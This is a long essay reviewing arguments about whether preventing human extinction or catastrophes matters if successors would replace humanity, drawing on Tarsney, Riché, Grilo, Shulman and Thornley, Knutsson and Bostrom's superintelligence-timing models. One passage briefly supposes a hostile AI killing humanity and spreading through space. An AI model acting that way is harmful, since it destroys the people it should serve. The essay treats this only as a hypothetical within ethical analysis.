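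Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason to expect safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a sensible society would spend more and more on safety. The risk of catastrophe would rise for a time and then fall towards zero. *High risk, low reward* ranks this among the best arguments available but raises several doubts. Most of the danger seems to come from new technology, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model it comes from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards the Earth. And each country would prefer to let others pay for safety. The paper does not consider whether advanced AI might end the danger.

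These are good reasons not to count on a safer future, but anyone who says another loss would follow has to be confident that the danger will not pass. Suppose the risk has only a 10% chance of falling to 0.1% after two centuries, and otherwise stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 16v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, which is 17 times its value if the danger were certain to continue.

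Vasco Grilo takes the argument about later losses further in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* He thinks that making extinction in the next few decades less likely mostly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049, and hardly changes the chance of an extremely good future. He compares this to a pen that disappears from your desk while you are out of the room for ten minutes. The pen is probably still in your home, and is much less likely to be on Mars.

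But how long a rescued world lasts depends on what threatened it. If we deflect an asteroid, we get the world we would have had without the asteroid. If the later risk of extinction is 0.1% a century, that world has about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand centuries. Reducing the chance of extinction from the asteroid by one percentage point therefore makes this long future about 0.37 percentage points more likely. Grilo's picture fits a rescue that leaves the cause of the danger in place, like a treaty that delays a war for a year.

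### Events that cancel the difference

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats later catastrophes and successors alike, as events after which our action no longer makes a difference. If we prevent extinction now but something else wipes humanity out in 5,000 years, the world is then as empty as it would have been if we had failed. If we fail but another civilisation appears in 5 million years, the world then has a civilisation in it, as it might have had if we had succeeded.

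Tarsney calls such events "exogenous nullifying events". "Exogenous" means that their probability does not depend on the action we are assessing. Humans may still cause them, for example by starting a war.

Suppose these events happen at an average rate of r a year, so r is 0.001 if one happens every thousand years. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. To value an action, Tarsney takes the difference it would make in each future year if nothing had cancelled it, multiplies this by e^(−rt), and adds up the results. He then multiplies the total by p, the amount by which the action raises the chance of survival.

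If a year with a civilisation is always better than an empty year by the same amount, d, and the future has no fixed end, the total is p × d/r, because the difference lasts 1/r years on average. A risk of 20% a century is a rate of about 0.0022 a year, so later catastrophes at that rate would end the benefit of survival after about 450 years on average.

Tarsney uses this method to compare two ways of spending a million dollars. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the alternative, he assumes that if everyone worked only on human survival for the next thousand years, humanity would be at least one percentage point more likely to survive that period. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance of survival by at least about two in a hundred trillion.

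He counts only benefits that come after those thousand years. If people stay on Earth and together live 6 billion healthy years annually, each year that the difference lasts adds an expected 0.00012 healthy years. The difference would have to last about 83 million years, on average, to match the public health programmes. If our descendants spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the benefits would grow so quickly that about 7,400 years would be enough.

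These figures are deliberately cautious. If spending a million dollars raised humanity's chance of survival by one in ten billion, and life on Earth were worth a hundred times as much each year as it is now, the difference would have to last only about 170 years. So whether later losses defeat the case for prevention depends heavily on how much our efforts achieve and how large a future they protect, as well as on how often catastrophes happen.

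Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume that successors would arise at most once in a million years on average, while later catastrophes could happen as often as once a century. So if the difference we make disappears quickly, it will be because something later destroyed humanity, not because a successor replaced it. He is also unsure that settling space would make us much safer. It would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not from engineered diseases or hostile AI, and most of the risks that worry people now were unimaginable a hundred years ago.

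### When a later catastrophe makes prevention more valuable

In the cases discussed so far, the later catastrophe leaves nothing behind. When people survive a catastrophe but are poorer, the threat of another one can have the opposite effect. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with an example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen on the same future date unless somebody averts them, and each would halve what people can consume.

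Losing half your income hurts more if you are already poor. If each catastrophe halves consumption and we measure hardship as 1 divided by consumption, hardship is 1 normally, 2 after one catastrophe and 4 after both. If only one catastrophe is coming, averting it reduces future hardship from 2 to 1. If the other is coming too, averting the first reduces hardship from 4 to 2, which is twice the benefit. People would be willing to give up 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert a single catastrophe, and 40% if the other were still coming.

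People would also give up only 60% of their consumption to avert both catastrophes, less than the 80% they would give up if the two separate values added up, because each sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes the next one more painful. Suppose averting either catastrophe costs 35% of whatever people have left.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
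| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

Each project is worthwhile on its own, since people would pay 40% and it costs 35%. But once they have paid for one, the other is worth only a third of what they have left, so they do best to avert only one catastrophe.

We can't solve this by starting with the best project and working down the list. Another of Martin and Pindyck's examples has three catastrophes. The benefits of averting the first far exceed the cost, while the benefits of averting either of the others exceed the cost only moderately. If we could avert just one, we should choose the first. Yet the best overall plan is to avert only the other two.

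The objection that another war would come anyway can become a reason to prevent this one, but only if losing a given percentage of income hurts poor people more than rich people, which is plausible but not certain. In that case, if the next war would leave survivors with half of what they had, sparing them the present war may matter more than it would in an otherwise peaceful century. Preventing this war saves only the years in between if the next one would kill everyone.

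### Would other civilisations use what we left?

If other civilisations exist, they might one day reach the stars that our descendants would have settled. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of forum posts, Riché (2025) sets out two hypotheses about them. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that other spacefaring civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources we would have used. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that they would create about as much value with each unit of resources as we would. If both are true, little is lost in the long run when humanity fails to settle space.

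Riché's best guess is that others would recover 84% of the resources. This figure depends on an estimate of how common spacefaring civilisations are and on a choice between theories of rational decision. Under causal decision theory, we should consider only what our actions cause, while under evidential decision theory, we should consider everything our actions are evidence for.

The choice of theory matters because a large enough universe would contain exact copies of us, living on planets with the same history as the Earth and making the same decisions we make. On the evidential theory, we should count the consequences of their decisions as well as ours. Up to a point, a universe with more civilisations also has more of these copies, so it gets more weight in the calculation. In such a universe, neighbouring civilisations are also more likely to take whatever we leave.

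Suppose the universe is equally likely to be crowded or empty apart from us. Others would use 90% of our resources in the crowded universe and none in the empty one, so the average is 45%. If we give the crowded universe nine times as much weight because of the extra copies, the average rises to 81%, although we have learned nothing new about aliens. Riché's weights also account for the smaller share of space that each civilisation gets in a crowded universe.

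His 84% is therefore an average weighted by how much our decisions matter in each kind of universe, not the chance that aliens will reach the stars near us. He says the hypothesis is mostly wrong if we ignore our copies.

Let s be the value that other civilisations would create with each unit of resources, as a fraction of what we would create. If they recover 84% of the resources, the share of our future's value that extinction destroys is:

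1 − 0.84s

If any others who take our place do as well as we would (s = 1), the loss is 0.16. If they do half as well, the loss is 0.58. The loss is larger on the other estimates of how much they would recover.

| Share of resources recovered | Loss if s = 1 | Loss if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (best guess, counting copies) | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 64% (cautious estimate, counting copies) | 0.36 | 0.68 |
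| At most 50% (best guess, ignoring copies) | At least 0.50 | At least 0.75 |
| At most 1% (cautious estimate, ignoring copies) | At least 0.99 | Almost 1 or more |

Even with the 84% figure, the replacement claim would hold only if s were at least 1.19, meaning the others would have to use the resources about 19% better than we would. If they filled space with suffering, s would be negative and the loss would be greater than if nobody came.

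All of the estimates depend on how common civilisations are, and we know very little about that. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often they arise differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰. Riché argues that more uncertainty makes saturation more likely, because crowded universes get the most weight, but this holds only if one accepts that weighting. He also notes that some stars would have burned out before latecomers arrived, which he thinks could lower his figure to about 79%.

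He guesses that s is between 0.95 and 0.99. His main reason is that we have very little idea how descending from humans rather than aliens would affect what a civilisation does in the distant future, so we should start by assuming that ours is typical. Two readers of his posts disagreed. One said that we have some control over what humans do but none over what aliens do, so we can try to steer our own future towards the best outcomes. The other pointed out that if we could make our civilisation's future much better or much worse, it is unclear which version an average alien civilisation should resemble. This reader thought we should instead compare our prospects with those of a civilisation picked at random, and that we might reasonably conclude that ours are better or worse.

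It seems sensible to start by assuming that we are typical, but this does not fully justify 0.95, because being unable to tell whether others would do better or worse is different from knowing that they would do about the same. Riché uses a more cautious 0.9 when he works out the practical consequences, and the loss is then about a quarter. He thinks this would make it less important to prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics from causing extinction, and more important to ensure that any civilisation that leaves the Earth is a good one. A hostile AI that killed us and then spread through space could be worse than extinction alone, since it might take resources that others would have used well.

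Greaves measures losses against extinction, so extinction always counts as a 100% loss, whether or not anyone would take our place. That percentage therefore doesn't measure how much successors matter. We should also look at the absolute size of the loss, because even a small share of an enormous future is enormous. The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars. If our descendants would have settled all of them and others would settle only 84%, 32 billion would stay empty. At Tarsney's modest figure of 300 million people per star, that is room for almost ten billion billion people at any one time.

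### Could intelligent life evolve again on Earth?

Another intelligent species from Earth might also take our place, as Bostrom suggested. Grilo thinks this would very probably happen. In a comment on Greaves's paper, he treats it as one case of her idea that a competitor might replace *Homo sapiens*.

He considers a repeat of the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, 66 million years before humans appeared. He doubles that figure and assumes that a new intelligent and sentient species would take 132 million years to evolve on average, with the same chance in every year. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that no such species ever evolves is e^(−1,000/132), or 0.0513%. A catastrophe that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees and other close relatives alive. If a new species would then take 5.5 million years to evolve on average, the same formula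 gives a chance of about one in 10⁷⁹ that none ever does.

Nobody should be that confident about anything in biology, and Grilo accepts that the true chance is higher because his model may be wrong. The main problem is that he has only one case to learn from. Tarsney says we have very little data on how ordinary mammalian intelligence turns into human intelligence, and that our best evidence, our own existence, may mislead us. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved. Suppose intelligence usually takes 10 billion years to evolve after a mass extinction, so most planets become uninhabitable first. The inhabitants of the few planets where it evolved early would see a history much like ours and might conclude that intelligence evolves easily.

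If the true average is 10 billion years, the chance that no intelligent species evolves in the next billion is about 90%. Even someone who is 90% sure of Grilo's figure, and gives the 10-billion-year average only a 10% chance, should put the chance that the Earth stays without intelligent life at about 9%. That is nearly 180 times his estimate.

For a full recovery, as Grilo defines it, a new species would also have to reach our present position, with about the same chance of becoming a kind civilisation that spreads to other stars. The new species might never develop science or industry, or might use them cruelly. Human survivors of a collapse would have our crops, ruins and books, but a species that appeared 132 million years later would have to start without them.

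Even if we accept Grilo's estimate and assume that the new species would do as well as we would, its late arrival would still be a loss. If humanity would otherwise stay on Earth for the next billion years, extinction would leave the planet without a civilisation for an average of 132 million years, a loss of about 13%. If the new species would do only half as well as we would, the loss would be about 57%.

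Now suppose that humanity would last only another million years before some other catastrophe ended it. If humanity went extinct now, the world would lose almost all of those million years, because a new species could evolve after the later catastrophe just as it could after an early one. Going extinct now would start the wait for a successor sooner, but that makes up for less than 1% of the loss. In Tarsney's terms, if catastrophes happen once in a million years and successors evolve once in 132 million, the difference between surviving and going extinct now lasts about 992,000 years on average, compared with a million years if there were no successors at all.

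A successor species that takes 132 million years to arrive can replace much of what humanity would have done only if humanity would otherwise have lasted for tens or hundreds of millions of years. So someone who thinks humanity will soon destroy itself anyway strengthens their argument very little by adding that another species would evolve.

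## What a comparison of end states leaves out

Even if the replacement claim is right about the long run, preventing the war would still have value because many people would die in it. Suppose the second world government lasts as long as the first would have and treats people just as well, so that a century later it makes no difference whether the war took place. The people killed in the war would still have died. Strictly, C includes those deaths, but someone who argues that a catastrophe changes nothing usually compares only the end states and can easily overlook them.

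### The people alive now

Say the war would kill 50 million people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average. A treaty that makes it one percentage point less likely saves an expected 500,000 lives and 20 million years of life. Many survivors would go hungry, lose their homes or bury their children. The war would also cut short what people were doing, such as raising a family or organising opposition to the government. These losses don't depend on what the world is like a century later, or on whether the old government was good.

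Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify spending much more on prevention. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war imply a total risk of about 17% over the next hundred years, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

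The measures they recommend include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that these measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would make a global catastrophe in that decade at least 0.1 percentage points less likely, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and we discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the measures are worth their cost even if we count only the benefits to them.

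Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to be cautious. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's usual value for a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost. They leave out people in other countries and catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion.

The estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk is the weakest part of the calculation. It rests on the claim that, across a huge number of imagined worlds that fit what we knew in 2025, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Nobody can test that judgement. On the calculation's cautious assumptions, the measures pay for themselves for living Americans if they cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. That is 4% of the risk if the risk is 1.85% a decade, but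 over 40% of it if Ord's estimates are ten times too high.

Leaving out the far future also changes which measures look best. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one, so work against nuclear war does more to save people alive now than to protect later generations. Refuges in which a few people could survive and rebuild would mainly protect later generations, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only as far as citizens want to help future generations, but even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

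"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues for basing this spending on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, partly because a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as that government would. Someone who believes that preventing a catastrophe only replaces one bad state with another in the long run therefore still has to explain why governments should not pay for the measures that pass this analysis.

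### Would equally happy successors make up for the deaths?

On the total view, deaths are bad because they reduce the sum of wellbeing, and new lives can restore it. Suppose that 8 billion people would each live another 40 years with a welfare of 1 a year, for a total of 320 billion. Somebody kills them all painlessly and creates 8 billion new beings who also live for 40 years with the same welfare. The total is unchanged, so on this view the killing is neutral, and if the new beings lived for 41 years, the killing would make the world better. Philosophers say that people are replaceable on the total view.

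The new lives make up for the deaths only if they would not have existed otherwise. If the Earth had room for both groups, killing the first would waste 320 billion units of welfare. Similarly, a rise in births after a war adds to the total only to the extent that there would have been fewer births in peacetime. On a person-affecting view, the new beings do not make up for the deaths at all, because the people who died are no better off for having successors.

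Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of this problem. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) uses the problem to accuse critics of negative utilitarianism of a double standard. These critics object that negative utilitarians would have to kill everyone if they could, which is the objection behind J. J. C. Smart's example of the painless weapon. Ingemar Hedenius made this objection in Swedish in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958. Many who have repeated it since are sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no alternative would lead to a greater total of wellbeing.

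Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians would also have to kill everyone in some situations. In one of his cases, somebody can replace everyone on Earth with genetically modified beings or sentient machines whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. In another, the world is already a paradise without suffering, and killing its inhabitants would make room for beings with slightly more total wellbeing.

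Sometimes only traditional utilitarianism favours the killing. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and its replacements would have 200 and 50. Replacing everyone would raise the balance of happiness over suffering from 80 to 150, so a traditional utilitarian should do it. A negative utilitarian should not, because suffering would rise from 20 to 50.

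### The utilitarian replies

A traditional utilitarian could accept that the killing would be right and try to make that conclusion less shocking. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö hopes that wiser and happier beings will one day replace us, and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. He may mean a peaceful, gradual change, but someone could use the same picture to defend a violent one. Knutsson replies that we find killing easiest to justify when it prevents harm, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Creating extra happiness seems a much weaker justification.

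This answer helps the negative utilitarian less than it seems to. If the world were a paradise apart from a few mild headaches, negative utilitarianism would still imply that it was right to kill everyone, which is not comparable to stopping a murderer. Knutsson also defends his side by denying that positive wellbeing exists. He says that even his greatest successes have felt mainly like relief. This denial is far more controversial than his main argument, which doesn't depend on it.

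Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in real life. Knutsson agrees that there are strong practical reasons against it, but he thinks defenders of both theories can appeal to them. Both kinds of utilitarian achieve more by cooperating with people who want to live, and negative utilitarians must also consider the suffering that might follow human extinction, among wild animals or in minds created by an AI. He says it isn't obvious which theory is more likely to recommend the killing in practice.

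Utilitarians also say that people usually do the most good by following rules such as "do not kill", and by becoming the kind of person who would never consider mass murder. Knutsson points out that, according to utilitarianism, mass killing would still be right whenever it led to the best results. And a president or dictator might do more good by being willing to break such rules when the stakes are enormous.

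According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism also apply to classical utilitarianism, but he offers new ones that he thinks apply only to the negative version. The reply argues that classical utilitarianism faces counterparts to these too.

Knutsson's argument concerns which of two theories is more plausible, so it does not show that either is false. But it does mean that anyone who says nothing is lost when equally happy successors take over must say the same about a killer who replaces everyone on Earth overnight with equally happy people. Most of us would not say that, so we must think that something besides total happiness matters.

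### Rights and consent

It seems to matter that killing people wrongs them, whatever happens afterwards. A familiar objection to utilitarianism is that a doctor may not kill one patient to save five others with the patient's organs. Someone who kills 8 billion people to make room for happier beings treats all of them as the doctor would treat that patient. This objection would not apply if everyone freely chose to have fewer children and leave the Earth to successors, as in Shiller's proposal for gradual replacement.

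Rights of this kind explain why nobody may start the war, even to bring a better government to power, but they don't fully explain why other people should make sacrifices to prevent it. An asteroid violates nobody's rights, yet we would have strong reason to deflect one that was about to kill everyone, even if an equally happy species would quickly take our place. That reason has to come from what the victims would lose, or from their claim to our help.

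A defender of the replacement claim can therefore agree that causing a catastrophe would be monstrous and still think preventing one achieves little in the long run. But they can't conclude that we have little reason to prevent it, because people in danger have a claim to help whatever happens in the long run.

### The value of humanity continuing

Humanity could also end without anyone dying early, if people stopped having children. Several philosophers think this would be a loss even apart from the happiness future people would have had. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) describes three such views and argues against them.

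Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and natural wonders are, and that anyone who appreciates this value will want humanity to survive. Samuel Scheffler thinks the value of humanity gives us reason to extend the chain of generations in conditions that help people flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that people in the past made great sacrifices for later generations in the hope that those generations would exist and have lives worth living, and that we would wrong the people who made these sacrifices by letting humanity end.

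If any of these views is right, it could matter whether humans or equally happy machines inhabit the future. How much it matters depends on whether the machines would carry on what we value about humanity. Machines that kept our languages and remembered our history might carry on much of it, while machines that had never heard of us would not. These views give us little reason to prevent a war between two human governments, because humanity continues either way, though such a war might destroy a culture valuable for its own sake.

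These reasons no longer hold when future lives would be bad enough. Fanciullo compares a future in which everyone is miserable forever with one in which the last generation dies out peacefully around 2200. He thinks extinction would clearly be better. Frick and Scheffler can agree, because Frick allows that very bad lives could defeat our reason to preserve humanity, and Scheffler cares about more than bare survival.

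Fanciullo then asks how much value humanity's survival adds when lives are only slightly bad. Suppose 1,000 more people will live, each life is worth either 1 or −1, and humanity's survival is worth an extra 100. If 460 of the lives are good and 540 are bad, total welfare is −80, but the extra 100 raises the future's value to +20. Survival would then be better than extinction even though most lives were not worth living, which Fanciullo finds hard to accept.

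If the extra value instead counted only when total welfare was positive, improving a single life in a future with 500 good lives and 500 bad ones would raise the value of that future from 0 to 102. Fanciullo thinks any such cut-off is arbitrary, and that this gives us reason to prefer the view that only the welfare of future people counts.

The extra value might avoid this problem if it grew gradually, for example by adding a tenth to total welfare whenever that total is positive. It would then never make a bad future better than extinction, and there would be no sudden jump. A human future with a total welfare of 100 would still be worth 110, making it better than an equally happy future without humanity. This is enough to resist the claim that such successors would be just as good.

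Fanciullo's example also deliberately leaves out early deaths. If a catastrophe kills people who would have gone on to live good lives, they lose those lives even if everyone born later would be miserable. Their loss may be small compared with the misery that extinction would prevent, but it is still a reason to save them.

### If everyone alive will die anyway

It matters a great deal if a catastrophe makes people die sooner, even though everyone alive today will die of something. A woman who dies at 30 instead of 80 loses fifty years, and no doctor would refuse to treat her just because she was going to die eventually.

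The point about mortality is stronger when the surest way to avoid a catastrophe is to give up something that could keep people alive much longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines such a case from a person-affecting point of view. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone but might also cure diseases and ageing. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

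In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If we build it and it goes well, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone immediately. Building it now increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how much life a success would add. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

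Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. In the simplest version of this model, the best plan is to wait about nine years, until the risk is about 19%. Another year of work would then lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of other causes during that year, and roughly four in five of them would have survived the launch, so further delay would no longer save lives.

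A more cautious version discounts future years by 3% annually and assumes that each extra year matters less in a very long life. It also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. The forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times under these assumptions.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
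|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

If the risk can't fall, these assumptions lower the highest acceptable level from 97% to between 50% and 80%. Waits are longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before using it widely. He says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because attempts to impose a pause could backfire.

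Even in these models, preventing an AI catastrophe is very valuable if we do it by making the technology safer. In the simplest model, each percentage-point cut in the risk at launch adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy, while the same cut in the risk that an asteroid kills everyone adds about five months in a world where people have 40 years left. Bostrom's argument counts against preventing the catastrophe by long delay or by never building superintelligence.

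It would count for less on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The best date to launch superintelligence would then be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people see little value in extreme old age mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

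An average may not show who gains and who loses. If 97% of people were certain to die so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would think this acceptable. In Bostrom's main case, by contrast, everyone faces the same risk, but they have not agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

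He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but Bostrom also says that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. The more cautious version of the model is meant to reflect such attitudes, but under it an immediate launch is still the best choice at a 5% risk unless safety research is progressing very fast.

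Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to go on. Bostrom replied that although caring about one's children is a reason to delay superintelligence, caring about elderly parents is a reason to hurry it. That may be roughly true of relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address people's wish for the world to go on, which he left for later work.

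Another reader imagined earlier generations reasoning in the same way. They would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. On a strictly person-affecting view, they would not have wronged us, since we would never have existed. Anyone who finds that hard to believe must give some weight to people who don't exist yet, which lowers the acceptable risk. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from the person-affecting view, which he regards as only one part of a more complicated morality.

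## Deciding when the comparison is uncertain

Few people are certain of any one moral view, and nobody knows what K or C would be. Someone who finds the replacement claim fairly convincing still has to decide whether to support the peace treaty.

### A sum with three cases

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the two futures are equally good, a 30% chance that preventing the war gains 15 units of value, and a 20% chance that it loses 10. The expected gain is:

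0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.5

Preventing the war is worth something in expectation even though you think the replacement claim is more likely to be true than either alternative. If you became 90% sure of the claim and divided the other 10% in the same proportions as before, the expected gain would be 0.06 × 15 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.5. Raising the probability of the replacement claim shrinks the expected value of prevention, but the other two cases determine whether that value is positive or negative. If the replacement claim stays at 50%, prevention does harm in expectation once the chance of a loss exceeds 30%. At 30%, the gains and losses cancel out, because 0.2 × 15 and 0.3 × 10 are both 3.

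A new argument for the replacement claim may also change the balance between the other two cases. Suppose you learn that the old government was crueller than you thought, and you move 20 percentage points of probability from the case where prevention brings a gain to the case where the futures are equal. The expected gain is then 0.1 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.5. So we need to ask which case the new argument makes less likely.

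Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that any effort to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one more likely. A cautious person might therefore give possible losses extra weight. Counting the loss in the example twice reduces the expected gain from prevention from 2.5 to 0.5, and counting it three times reduces it to −1.5.

If you could find out which case is real before deciding, you would prevent the war only when doing so gained something, for an expected value of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. That is 2 units more than you could expect without the information. We can't get this information in time, but our descendants might.

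### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply unsure what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill added that people who survive can still let humanity die out later, whereas no one can reverse extinction. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves other choices open.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, and that if humanity survives, there is a 50% chance of a future worth 10, a 40% chance of a mildly bad one worth −2, and a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −42. The average is 5 − 0.8 − 4.2 = 0, so survival seems no better than extinction. But if our descendants could recognise either kind of bad future and peacefully end it, both would be worth about 0, and survival would be worth about 5.

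*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from Rozendal's thesis, objects that an option has value only if someone will use it well. Our descendants would have to be able and willing to change course. If they were that wise, powerful and cooperative, their future would probably be good already. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection, and a 2023 forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, collects several versions of it.

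Suppose decent people run the mildly bad future and would end it, while a cruel regime runs the terrible one and would not. Our descendants would then end four out of five bad futures, but this would raise the value of survival only from 0 to 0.8, because most of the expected harm comes from the terrible one.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that future people would need more than good intentions. If settling space would be bad, they would have to recognize that, give up the wealth it offered, and stop every group that wanted to go ahead. A writer quoted in the forum post notes that settlers would find it very hard to coordinate once they had spread to distant stars. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at only 0.07 in a model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

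Even a thoughtful humanity might not choose what you would. A commenter on the post expected that people might knowingly accept enormous suffering for greater happiness, or insist on harsh punishment for outsiders and dissenters. Another noted that keeping our options open also leaves open the possibility that we lose control and end up with a worst-case future.

These objections reduce option value without removing it. Lukas Gloor, quoted in the post, denies that a 1% to 20% credence in views that value creating happiness is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, but he accepts that option value makes it quite a bit more important. Our descendants will know more, and may discover considerations that change how we think about the worst futures.

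Option value is easier to defend when the choice is between two governments. The option that matters is removing a bad government. Its subjects have good reason to want this, even if its rulers don't, but may be unable to do it. So preventing the war preserves option value if the old government would be easier to overthrow than the victors', and loses option value if the old government would be harder to overthrow.

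### Complete and partial ignorance

So far, we have assumed that we can put a number on each possibility. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we have no good grounds for any precise estimate of an action's overall effects.

*Axiological Cluelessness* distinguishes two forms of ignorance about the value of the distant future. In the strong form, we know nothing about whether it will be good or bad. For every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia, so we should give both the same probability, and the expected value of the distant future is zero. In the weak form, we know something, but so little that we should allow for our ignorance when we make decisions.

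The evidence for this comes mostly from forecasting. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for twenty years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Even population and climate projections seldom go beyond the next century or so, whereas calculations of the value of survival often assume that lives will be good for millions of years. The preprint also cites Karl Popper, who argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because knowing a future discovery now would mean having already made it.

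This is good evidence that we can't predict events in the distant future, but the strong form requires more than that. You may have no idea what a friend will be doing in ten years and still expect her to be trying to make her life go well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly argue that few future agents will want the opposite of what we want. Their argument doesn't depend on extending any trend, and if it gives us even a slight reason to expect good futures more than bad ones, the strong form is false.

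*Axiological Cluelessness* tests both forms on a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of a biological existential catastrophe this century by 1% of its current level. They assumed that such a catastrophe would cost 10¹⁶ years of life, which is ten billion people for a million years. The cost of saving one year of life is then:

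$250 billion ÷ (expected catastrophes this century × years of life lost × 0.01)

In one of the preprint's six estimates, the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 12,500, and saving a year of life costs about $31. The preprint compares this with about $100 for the most effective health charities recommended by GiveWell. Work on biological risks is cheaper in five of the six estimates.

If we know nothing about the distant future, only the people alive now count. Eight billion people with 50 years left each would lose 4 × 10¹¹ years, so prevention costs 25,000 times more per year of life saved, and the $31 estimate rises to about $780,000. The preprint gives only about $7,900, apparently because it uses 0.99 instead of 0.01 in this part of the calculation. It concludes that biological work is still more cost-effective than the charities on one estimate. With the intended 0.01, the cheapest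 estimate is about $3,100, and the charities are more cost-effective on every estimate.

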